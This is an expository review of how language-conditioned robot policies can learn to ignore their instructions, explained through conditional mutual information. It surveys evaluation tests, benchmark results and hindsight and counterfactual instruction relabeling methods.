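# Hindsight and Counterfactual Instruction Relabeling for Language-Conditioned Robot Policies

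## Why a robot policy can learn to ignore its instruction

A language-conditioned robot policy is a model that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs the robot's next movements. Most such policies learn from recordings of a person steering a robot arm through a task. Each recording contains the images and the movements, and someone labels it with a sentence that names the task. Instruction relabeling attaches new sentences to existing recordings. In hindsight relabeling, the new sentence describes what the robot did. In counterfactual relabeling, it names something else the robot could have done in the same situation, and new movements that carry it out replace the recorded ones.

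Both methods address the same problem. A policy can finish training with a success rate above 90% and still make little use of its instruction, because the image alone was enough to identify the task. Whether this happens depends heavily on which tasks were recorded in which scenes, and basic information theory explains why.

### Recordings, behavior cloning and VLAs

A recording of this kind is a trajectory, which is a sequence of observations and actions. An observation, o, is what the robot's cameras (and often its joint sensors) register at one moment. An action, a, is a small motion command or a short sequence of them. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual format, in which every timestep of a trajectory has the same instruction, l. A trajectory of 300 frames therefore yields 300 training triples (o, l, a) that all share one instruction.

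Behavior cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action for each observation and instruction. Write π(a | o, l) for the probability that the policy assigns to action a when it receives o and l. Training adjusts the policy to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −E[ log π(a | o, l) ]

E stands for the average over all triples in the dataset. The loss on a triple is zero if the policy gives the recorded action probability 1. With base-2 logarithms, it is one bit at probability 1/2, and it rises steeply as the probability nears zero. Many recent policies produce continuous motions by refining random noise step by step (diffusion and flow matching), and their loss has a different formula with the same aim. In every version, the loss depends only on how well the policy matches the recorded action, and no term measures whether the sentence contributed to that match.

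The model trained by behavior cloning is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA starts from a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can, for instance, describe a photograph. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) traces VLAs to RT-2, whose developers fine-tuned a VLM to output robot actions as discrete tokens, just as it outputs text. Some later VLAs add a separate network, the action expert, which turns the VLM's internal features into continuous motion. Developers start from a VLM because it can tell a mug from a bowl before any robot training, and they want the robot to inherit that ability.

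### The information argument

Two groups have given nearly the same explanation of why the inheritance can fail. Both use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n.

Let H(a | o) be the uncertainty that remains about the recorded action once the observation is known, and H(a | o, l) the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known as well. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

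I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l)

The conditional mutual information I(a; l | o) measures how much the instruction l reduces uncertainty about the action a once the images o are known. The lowest loss a policy can reach is H(a | o, l) if it uses both inputs and H(a | o) if it uses only the images. Using the instruction therefore lowers the best achievable loss by I(a; l | o). When this quantity is zero, a policy that ignores the instruction can do as well as one that uses it.

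Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity has a second form:

I(a; l | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the scene. In a dataset with one task per scene and one sentence per task, that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides.

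Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this information collapse and blame the way people collect robot data. An operator sets up a scene and performs one task in it over and over, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". They also reach the result through Bayes' rule:

π(a | o, l) = p(l | a, o) · p(a | o) / p(l | o)

By Bayes' rule, the policy p(a | o, l) equals p(a | o) p(l | a, o) / p(l | o), where a is the action, o is the observed scene and l is the instruction. If the scene alone determines the instruction, knowing the action doesn't help predict it, so p(l | a, o) equals p(l | o). The two terms cancel, leaving p(a | o), a policy that doesn't depend on the instruction.

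*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025), which introduced BayesVLA, covers the more realistic case in which the scene almost determines the instruction. If H(l | o) is at most a small number ε, the best loss without the instruction is at most ε higher than the best loss with it. A vision-only policy can therefore achieve almost the same loss, and it is the simpler function to learn.

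The inequality shows that the two solutions score about the same, but it does not prove that training will settle on the simpler one. The evidence for that preference comes from outside robotics. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each training example joined an image of a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough, or nearly enough, to predict the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit and did not react at all to changes in the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that a network gives up such a shortcut when the gain in prediction, added up over the training data, outweighs the extra complexity. By this rule, a small ε can be enough if the dataset is large, but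 no amount of data is enough if the information is exactly zero.

In *APT*, a follow-up by some of the BayesVLA researchers, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a reason specific to VLAs. The action expert usually starts from random weights and learns only from robot data, so it has no earlier language training to keep it from learning the vision-only solution.

The literature has several names for this outcome. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call it the vision shortcut. They describe scenes where many tasks are feasible but the training data demonstrates only a few of them, so the policy infers the task from the scene instead of the instruction.

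### A mug and a bowl

In a simple example, a mug and a bowl always sit in the same places on a table, and many recordings of a robot arm all start from the same view. To keep the arithmetic easy, the arm can only reach for the mug or reach for the bowl.

Suppose that in every recording the robot picks up the mug, and the label is "pick up the mug". The observation alone determines the action, so I(a; l | o), the mutual information between action and label given the observation, is 0 bits. A policy that always reaches for the mug achieves the lowest possible training loss. If asked for the bowl, it will probably still fetch the mug, because training never penalized it for ignoring the label.

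Now suppose half the recordings pick up the mug and half pick up the bowl, and each label names the object. The image alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, and the label removes all of it. A vision-only policy can do no better than give each action probability 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit per recording. A policy that uses the label can reach zero loss, so training now pushes the policy to use it.

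Most real datasets lie between these two cases. If the robot picks up the bowl in one recording out of a hundred and the mug in the rest, the instruction provides about 0.08 bits of information, and a policy that always reaches for the mug is right 99 times out of 100.

If the mug-only recordings instead use five equally frequent sentences, such as "pick up the mug", "grab the cup" and "lift the mug off the table", the scene no longer determines the sentence, and H(l | o) rises from 0 to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the robot still always reaches for the mug, so seeing the action does not help to guess which sentence came with the recording. H(l | o, a) is therefore also 2.32 bits, and the difference between the two is 0.

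| Recordings from the same opening view | Uncertainty about the instruction, scene known | The same, with the action also known | Information about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mug, one wording | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All mug, five wordings | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Half mug, half bowl, one wording each | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half mug, half bowl, five wordings each | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |

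H(l | o) is therefore only an upper bound on the information. A low bound keeps the information low, but raising the bound doesn't necessarily increase it. This distinction is easy to miss because Xu and colleagues introduce the problem in the BayesVLA paper as an imbalance: a trajectory has many frames but only one sentence, so language is far less diverse than vision and action. Writing a new paraphrase for every frame could fix that imbalance completely without increasing the information in the mug-only dataset. The variety that matters is the number of different tasks recorded in the same scene.

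### How much real datasets leave to the instruction

Xu and colleagues estimated H(l | o) for BayesVLA by training a classifier to predict the instruction from a single random frame of a trajectory. The remaining uncertainty was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark widely used in this literature, and 7.2 × 10⁻² on their own pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions.

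The second figure looks low, because each of those scenes holds four objects with the target chosen at random, which should leave 2 bits of uncertainty in the first frame. The classifier may have memorized training images. The random choice of frame probably matters too, because a frame from late in a trajectory shows the gripper already closing on its target, which reveals the task. Likewise, with the mug and the bowl, the instruction provides 1 bit of information in the opening view and none once the gripper hovers over the mug. An average over all frames therefore understates how much the instruction matters when the robot chooses its target.

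A cleaner measure is scene entropy, which *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines as the uncertainty about the task given only the initial scene. All paraphrases of a task share one label, so the measure counts tasks instead of sentences. LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks have a scene entropy of 0.880 bits. Nearly all of that comes from LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a single scene. This suite holds a quarter of the tasks, so it contributes ¼ × log₂ 10, or about 0.83 bits. For their own benchmark, Guo and colleagues put 75 tasks in six starting configurations, four of them with 16 tasks each, and reached 3.782 bits.

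Lian and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO without instructions and compared it with the same model trained normally. The vision-only policy succeeded on 90.2% of trials in the Spatial suite (97.8% with instructions), 99.6% in Object (98.8%) and 86.0% in Long (92.0%). In Goal it succeeded on only 9.8% (97.4%), about the 10% expected from picking blindly among ten tasks. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, removing language lowered success by only about three points, from 47.8% to 44.6%.

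Their third comparison is less convincing. On two large real-robot datasets, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the vision-only model ended training with an action loss of 0.13 and the full model with 0.08. Lian and colleagues describe these losses as comparable, but the first is more than 50% higher. The losses are not measured in bits, so they can't be converted into an amount of information. Still, the gap suggests that the instructions in these datasets help somewhat in predicting actions.

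The model that scored 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal learned by ordinary behavior cloning, with no special provision for language. Its training recordings showed scenes in which any of ten tasks was possible, and that was enough for it to learn to use the instruction, at least on the tasks it had trained on. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports the same split within a single VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, over 21,350 simulated episodes. When the starting state was held fixed and the instruction was swapped for another task's, the policy followed the new instruction in LIBERO-Goal but ignored it in scenes whose layout predicted the task.

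This is the case for working on the data. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental long-term solution, though their own method changes the training objective instead. They note that re-collecting or re-annotating existing data at scale is expensive. Automatic relabeling is an attempt to get some of the benefit at lower cost.

### Three ways to change a training triple

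One can change the instruction in an existing triple (o, l, a) in three ways. People sometimes call all three "language augmentation", but they have quite different effects on I(a; l | o).

| Method | Observation | Instruction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase augmentation | unchanged | new wording for the same task | unchanged |
| Hindsight relabeling | unchanged | a description of what the robot did | unchanged |
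| Counterfactual relabeling | unchanged | another task that is feasible in the scene | new, and carries out the new instruction |

Paraphrase augmentation rewords an instruction without changing the task, for example by turning "pick up the mug" into "grab the cup". It is needed because a policy trained on only one phrasing may fail on another. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) finds far fewer unique words in robot datasets than in the text collections used to train language models to follow instructions. But as the table of bits shows, rewording does not change how much information the instruction gives about the task.

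Hindsight relabeling gives a recorded trajectory a new instruction that describes what the robot did, leaving the actions unchanged. If the recordings, half with the mug and half with the bowl, are all labeled "tidy the table", the instruction carries 0 bits of information about which object the robot picks up. Relabeling each recording "pick up the mug" or "pick up the bowl", according to what it shows, raises this to 1 bit without any new recordings.

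Hindsight relabeling can add much less information to the mug-only recordings, because any truthful description of them will mention the mug. It can still distinguish how the robot performs the task. If the robot takes the mug by the handle in some recordings and by the rim in others, a label that names the grip adds information about the action that is not in the scene. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* calls this How-level content, as opposed to the What-level choice of task. But no description will produce a recording of the bowl. The first formula for I(a; l | o) shows that the information cannot exceed H(a | o), the variety of behavior that the recordings contain for a given scene. Hindsight relabeling can at most reach this limit, because it adds no new behavior to the recordings.

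Counterfactual relabeling can raise the conditional mutual information between instruction and action given the observation. It pairs an observation with an instruction for something the robot did not do there and an action that carries it out. In the mug-only dataset, the bowl is a distractor that makes a second task plausible. A counterfactual triple keeps the image, sets the instruction to "pick up the bowl" and supplies a motion toward the bowl. With equal numbers of counterfactual and original triples, the conditional mutual information reaches 1 bit, the same as if somebody had recorded both tasks. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes its labels from earlier hindsight labels, since they describe behaviors that were possible in the observed scenes but that the robot never executed. The paper justifies the approach with the same conditional mutual information,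 for which it derives a lower bound.

The new action is the hardest part to obtain, but it is necessary. If "pick up the bowl" is paired with the recorded motion toward the mug, every label in the dataset goes with the same action, so the instruction again provides 0 bits of information about the action. Worse, the policy now has explicit training examples in which the instruction names one object and the correct output is to fetch the other.

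### What the measure leaves open

Conditional mutual information is a property of a dataset, so in principle one can compute it before any network exists. Even if using the instruction would lower the loss, the trained network may not follow it. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a policy will attend to language when language adds information about the action, and they present this as a reasonable conceptual model.

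The assumption can fail in either direction. A low value does not force a network to discard the sentence. Grant and colleagues gave several VLAs an empty prompt on LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time. Another VLA, π0.5, fell to 31.6%, and the much smaller SmolVLA to 0%, from normal rates of 89% or higher. The benchmark suite was the same, and the dependence on the prompt ran from almost none to total. So Lian and colleagues go a little too far when they write that information collapse prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the images capture. It removes the payoff for doing so. (SmolVLA's collapse is not proof of understanding either. A policy can break down when its usual sentence is missing without being able to follow a different one.)

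A high value also doesn't guarantee that a policy uses the instruction in the right way. The measure would still be one bit in the mug-and-bowl example if the labels were "A" and "B". It requires only that different actions come with different strings, and a network can meet that requirement by memorizing which string goes with which motion. Something like this seems to have happened in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They trained policies on their high-entropy scenes, where vision alone could not identify the task, and scored how often each policy went for the right target. In the scenes about spatial relations, the VLA π0 scored 98.2% on the training layouts and 0.0% after the experimenters swapped the objects' positions but kept the instruction. Its successor π0.5 fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. Both had learned to use the instruction, but π0 appears to have associated it with a fixed location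 on the table.

A network can encode the instruction and still not act on it. Grant and colleagues could identify which type of prompt a VLA had received from activity in its late layers with over 99% accuracy, including in models whose behavior hardly depended on the prompt. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) likewise found information about the target inside policies that mostly went for the object they associated with the scene when told to fetch a different visible one.

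Instruction grounding is the degree to which changing the instruction, in a fixed scene, changes the robot's behavior in the way the instruction requires. Because this is a property of behavior, measuring it requires testing the robot rather than computing a bit count from the training data. In the mug and bowl example, this means putting both on the table and asking for each in turn.

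## How to test whether a policy follows its instruction

A success rate counts all failed trials the same way, whatever the cause. Suppose a robot arm has learned to fetch a mug, and it fails a trial in which someone puts a bowl beside the mug and says "grab the bowl". The policy may have failed to process the word "grab" because every training label began with "pick up". The arm may have reached for the bowl and dropped it, or it may have fetched the mug, as it always does. Only in the last case did the policy clearly ignore the instruction.

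### Rewording, motor skill and grounding

Tolerance of rewording does not show that a policy follows its instruction. The correct behavior stays the same when "pick up the mug" becomes "grab the cup", so a policy that ignores language altogether also passes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of the LIBERO benchmark and found that success could drop from 95% to below 30% when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed. Changes to the instruction did much less harm because, as follow-up experiments showed, the models tended to ignore the instruction completely.

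*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores two kinds of language change separately. A semantic change rewords the instruction but keeps the task, while a task change alters the target object or the action. The performance of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all do well on standard LIBERO, nearly collapsed under task changes. That result has more than one possible cause, because the new tasks can involve new objects and require motions the policy never practiced. Averaging can also hide the difference between the two kinds of change. For example, the *LIBERO-PRO* results in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) include a suite score that averages rewording and task changes together with changes to the objects' appearance and position.

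A test should measure motor skill separately from instruction following. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) records whether the gripper comes close to the object the instruction names (Reach) and whether it then picks that object up (Lift). In scenes with one target and five distractors, π0.5 reached the target in 82% of trials and lifted it in 57%. GR00T N1.7, another VLA, reached it in 76% and lifted it in only 17%. The two policies reached the target almost equally often, so comparing only their lift rates, which differ more than threefold, would overstate the difference in how well they follow instructions.

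The reach results also show a weakness that the lift results would hide. In one set of tasks, the instruction identifies the target only by its position, and a second object of the same category is elsewhere on the table. Three of the four policies reached the correct object in 46% to 51% of trials, about the rate expected from choosing between the two at random.

Evaluations on new instructions, such as the one for the hindsight relabeling method DIAL, can involve all three abilities at once.

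### Why one task per layout hides the problem

Zhou and colleagues point out that each test task in standard LIBERO has the same instruction, objects and goal as a training task, with only slightly different starting positions. Outside the Goal suite, a layout usually comes with a single task, so a policy can get a perfect score by memorizing the training tasks.

Zhou and colleagues varied the instruction and the objects in the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood.

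The easiest check is to delete the instruction, as Grant and colleagues did, or to replace it with a vague one. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0 received only generic commands such as "do something". It completed the intended task in 29% to 43% of trials in three suites, but in 2.2% of trials in the Goal suite.

If the policy still succeeds under either check, it did not need the instruction. A drop in success proves little, as with SmolVLA's collapse. Testing whether the policy follows its instruction requires giving it a different one that makes sense.

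### The same-scene test and its ceiling

A same-scene test starts the policy from the same scene each time but changes the instruction, using only instructions the robot could carry out there. Hou and Zhao (2026) built a benchmark on this design in *LangGap* and noted that, with k tasks per scene, a policy that ignores language succeeds at most 1/k of the time.

The derivation is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy completes task i. Since the instruction has no effect on the policy, pᵢ is the same whichever instruction it receives. If a trial can complete only one of the tasks, these probabilities add up to at most 1. With every task tested equally often, the average success rate is

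(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k ≤ 1/k

If a policy ignores its instruction and is asked for a mug and a bowl equally often, it can succeed at most 50% of the time. A policy that always fetches the mug reaches this maximum because it succeeds on every mug request and fails on every bowl request. For LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, the maximum is 10%, which is about what Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy scored.

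Both conditions in the derivation matter. If the instruction names the mug in nine trials out of ten, a policy that always fetches the mug scores 90%. And if a trial continues after the robot has picked up the wrong object, a policy that picks up everything in turn will eventually succeed. Measures based on contact are especially prone to this second problem. In one set of Fang and colleagues' tests, π0 touched the object named in the instruction in 70.9% of trials and the object from the training task in 37.1%. The two figures add up to 108%, so it touched both objects in some trials.

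Scoring instructions in pairs makes the test stricter. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving models, starts two simulated runs from exactly the same state, including the random seed, and tells the model to turn left in one and drive straight on in the other. A model that ignores language does the same thing in both runs, so it can pass at most one. Its highest possible score is therefore 50% when the runs are scored separately, but zero when it must pass both. Another driving study, *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), also queries the model without an instruction and measures how much the instruction improves the prediction, so a model that would have turned left anyway gets no credit for obeying "turn left".

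According to *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), replacing "red mug" in an instruction with another red object can make the instruction ambiguous between two objects, select an object the gripper cannot hold, or break the program that checks for success. Hou and Zhao therefore verified in the simulator that the robot could grasp every new target and reach every new location.

A policy can also score above the ceiling by tying each instruction to a memorized motion, as π0 seems to have done in Guo and colleagues' experiments. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) addresses this by keeping the instruction and changing the scene, for example by mirroring it. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, and OpenVLA and π0 in none. A good same-scene test therefore uses object positions that the policy did not see in training.

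### New tasks in familiar scenes

Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and on 59 new ones that start from the same scenes, with 20 trials per task. The policy succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, where success depended heavily on what had changed from the original task.

| Change to the instruction | New tasks | Successful trials | Success rate |
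|---|---|---|---|
| Another object, Spatial scenes | 8 | 3 of 160 | 1.9% |
| Another object, Goal scene | 8 | 54 of 160 | 33.8% |
| Another object, Object scenes | 22 | 166 of 440 | 37.7% |
| Another target location | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0% |
| Another object of the same kind, identified by position | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| A drawer to open instead of an object to move | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

Tasks with a changed object had an overall success rate of 29.3%, compared with 0% on all 13 tasks with a changed location. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model ignores the target location more than any other part of the instruction. But 12 of the 13 location tasks use scenes from the Spatial suite, where tasks with a changed object had a success rate of only 1.9%, so most of the gap may be due to differences between suites.

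The 0% also doesn't reveal what the robot did instead. It may have carried the bowl to the usual plate, or it may have headed for the stove and missed. Hou and Zhao recorded only success, and the new tasks require motions that nobody had demonstrated in those scenes. (They went on to train on some of the new tasks, which helped a great deal with one task and much less with many.)

LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, fills this gap. It has 50 feasible tasks set in LIBERO layouts, each of which the policy rarely or never saw in that layout during fine-tuning. Fifteen tasks target objects that used to be background, ten name a different object, ten have several steps, and fifteen involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Over 50 trials per task, Fang and colleagues measured how often the gripper touched the named object, which they call the grounding rate, and how often the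 robot completed the task. They also measured how often the robot touched the object from the original training task and how often it completed that task, even though it had been told to do a different one.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the training task's object | Completed the named task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
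| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

These columns clear up most of what a success rate alone leaves unclear. π0.5 competently carried out the wrong task in 60.9% of trials, so most of its failures did not come from trouble handling an unfamiliar object.

Fang and colleagues then removed the training task's object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5 and from 1.1% to 14.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. So π0.5 already had the motor skill for many of these tasks but had gone for the familiar object instead. However, a policy that grabs any remaining object would also do better with one fewer object on the table, so the higher scores are not evidence of better grounding.

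The same behavior occurs on a real robot. Fang and colleagues set three identical cups in a row and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of taking the middle cup, one of taking the left cup, and one of taking the right cup. The robot took the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left cup, and in seven when asked for the right. In a longer task, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, and it often added the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

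### When the instruction changes the computation but not the target

*Encoded but Not in Control*, from October 2026, shows that it is too simple to say these policies ignore language. The study covers two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six objects, the researchers replaced the target's name in the instruction with the name of each of the other five objects in turn, without changing the scene or the rest of the sentence.

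Depending on the model, the robot went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Picking one of the six objects at random would have selected the named one about 17% of the time. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the named object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

The instruction still affected these models' performance. When the researchers replaced it with a random sentence, such as a remark about a cat and a lamp, π0.5's success rate in the Object suite fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and GR00T N1.7's fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. Someone who ran only this check might have concluded that both models were following their instructions.

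The researchers also converted the activity of the networks' intermediate layers into provisional actions, and compared those produced under altered instructions with those produced under the original. Naming another visible object generally shifted the provisional actions more than naming something absent from the scene, and a random sentence shifted them most. The shift measures only how far the prediction moved, not whether it moved toward the new target.

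The researchers could also recover the new target's name from the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that process the instruction. Since the instruction contained the name, recovering it does not show that either policy matched the name to an object on the table.

A comparison before and after fine-tuning is more suggestive. The original π0.5 grouped its internal representations of instructions by the object named. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. One would expect this change if the fine-tuning data had taught the model that the scene determines the task, although the researchers say they have not established a causal mechanism.

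Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the test in reverse, keeping the instruction and swapping the image. They trained a policy on short motions in a single direction, such as up or down, so the instruction alone specified the direction. With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98% of trials. With no image, this fell to 63%. With an image from a recording of the opposite motion, it fell to 35%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so the policy usually followed the image when it conflicted with the instruction.

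A model that ignores its instruction after fine-tuning on one dataset can follow it after fine-tuning on another. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with several plausible targets, in which each object appeared about equally often. They then changed the named object in 100 fixed scenes, and the policy reached the new target in 72% of trials, compared with 74% for the original. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 scored only 13.0%. The two experiments differ in simulator, robot and scoring, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is in the direction the information argument predicts. The choice of target depended on the instruction in Zhao and colleagues' data but not in LIBERO-Object.

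### Asking for something that is not there

The absent-target check requests an object that is missing from the scene. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single object on a table, such as ketchup, and asked for mustard. The right response is to leave the ketchup alone. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the wrong object, often in more than 75% of trials. In a larger test, π0.5 correctly refrained from picking anything up about 40% of the time, and the other standard VLAs did so 10% to 15% of the time. Vo and colleagues' system, which hides everything the instruction does not mention before the policy receives the image, did so about 95% of the time.

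This is unsurprising given the training data. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned all the policies on 2,000 demonstrations in which the robot picked up the only object on the table. The instruction added no information about the action, and no demonstration showed the robot staying still.

A policy can choose well between objects that are present and still fail this check. The version of π0.5 that followed Zhao and colleagues' swapped instructions 72% of the time also reached for some object in 99% of the trials where the named one was absent. The instruction influenced which object it reached for but had little effect on whether it reached. Relabeling does not obviously help, because hindsight and counterfactual labels are both paired with actions that carry them out. A policy is unlikely to learn to stay still unless its training data includes examples where that is the correct action.

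A policy can also pass the check through lack of skill, since a robot that drops everything will never pick up the wrong object. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each impossible task with a feasible version that starts from the same state. It counts a policy as refusing only if the policy completes the feasible version and also suppresses the behavior that belongs to the original task. Failing to finish the original task is not enough.

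### What a relabeling study needs

To show that new labels improved instruction grounding, a study needs at least these:

- **Distractors.** The scene must contain at least one other object or destination that the robot could plausibly act on, and the study should record which one the robot goes for as well as whether it succeeds.
- **Swapped instructions in fixed scenes.** Each scene needs two or more feasible instructions, tested equally often, so that the 1/k ceiling applies. Paraphrases of one task do not count toward k.
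- **A baseline trained on the same trajectories.** The baseline should differ only in its labels, because other changes to the data can also affect which object the robot reaches for. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 200 real demonstrations with 200 simulated ones that showed more varied objects, π0.5 reached the right target in 26 of 50 real-world trials instead of 19. A score from another paper is no substitute. For π0.5 with a different object named in LIBERO-Object scenes, Fang and colleagues report 5.8% success, *Encoded but Not in Control* 11.5%, and Hou and Zhao 37.7%.

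## Hindsight relabeling: describing what the robot did

Hindsight relabeling comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent (the program controlling the robot) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the agent is rewarded only for complete success, it almost never gets a reward early in training and has almost nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by changing the goal after the attempt. In the paper's example, a hockey shot misses the net on the right, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

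### Storing a failure as a success

Suppose a simulated robot arm has to push a box to a target position on a table. Hindsight Experience Replay works as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal, g, and acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. It stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer, along with g and the reward. If the box never reaches g, all these rewards are −1.
3. The algorithm picks a goal g′ that the agent did reach. In the simplest version, g′ is the place where the box ended up.
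4. It works out what the rewards would have been if g′ had been the goal, and stores the same steps a second time with g′ and the new rewards.
5. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer, which now holds both versions.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not how the box moves in response to them.

In a toy problem, the agent had to flip the bits of a string one at a time until it matched a target. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved this for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. Their algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none of them without it.

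Behavior cloning can use the same trick without rewards, by treating each trajectory as a demonstration of the goal it reached. However, a cloned policy copies whatever route the recording took, whereas a reinforcement learner can discover that a roundabout route to g′ is worse than a direct one.

### When the goal is a sentence

The third step assumes that the algorithm can name a goal that a given state satisfies. For the box, it only has to read off the position, but no equivalent function exists for sentences. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* that the instruction an attempt satisfied "is not observed and must be inferred".

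Many sentences can be true of the same trajectory. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, which introduced DIAL, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) point out that one motion can show how to pick up a Coke can, how to pick up the left can of three, and how to start clearing the table. *Hindsight Experience Replay* also allowed a choice of goals, but each was a position the box had occupied. Relabeling with sentences also requires choosing what kind of thing to describe and in how much detail.

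A true description of what the robot did is not always a useful command. A robot that knocks a can while pulling back its arm has moved the can, but nobody would ask for that. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) deals with part of this problem by checking whether the robot interacted with an object, instead of treating every state it passed through as a possible goal.

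The early language versions avoided most of these difficulties by working in simulators with simple vocabularies. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu et al., 2019) used a "teacher", a program that reads the simulator's internal state and describes the outcome. If the instruction is "Go to the armor" and the agent ends up at a blue torch, the teacher supplies "Go to blue torch", and the episode enters the buffer with that instruction as a success. The teacher also names an object the agent did not reach, and another copy of the episode enters the buffer with that instruction and no reward.

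In 3D rooms with seven objects, the agent reached the right one in 80% of episodes, compared with 8% for the same algorithm without relabeling. An episode ended as soon as the agent reached any object, so an agent that ignored its instruction could succeed in about one episode in seven, or 14%. Relabeling therefore produced an agent that used the instruction.

Chan and colleagues also tested descriptions of outcomes that nobody wanted. In a grid world, the agent had to reach colored goal tiles, and stepping on lava ended the episode. One group of agents received labels such as "Reach red lava" after such accidents, and another received no description of them. With six lava tiles on the grid, the agents that received the lava labels succeeded about 80% of the time, and the others 63%. Walking to a lava tile takes much the same skill as walking to a goal tile, and the label tells the agent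 which of the two it has just done. (Each result averages only two training runs.)

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the name "hindsight instruction relabeling" for a similar procedure. At each step, its algorithm lists the statements that are not yet true of the scene, since a statement that was already true before the robot moved doesn't describe anything the robot did.

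A program that labels episodes by reading the simulator's state works only in the simulator. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a neural network that learns to write the labels from the agent's own successes. If the agent earns a reward for "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", that instruction must fit the final state, so the two form a training example. The trained network then writes instructions for the failed episodes.

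Cideron and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid with ten objects that differed in shade, size, color and type. They turned on relabeling after 1,000 successes, when the relabeling network got only about 18% of instructions right. The agent began to improve anyway, its new successes gave the network more examples, and the network's accuracy rose to 78%. The agent ended up nearly as good as one with a perfect scripted teacher. An agent trained without relabeling stayed close to random behavior.

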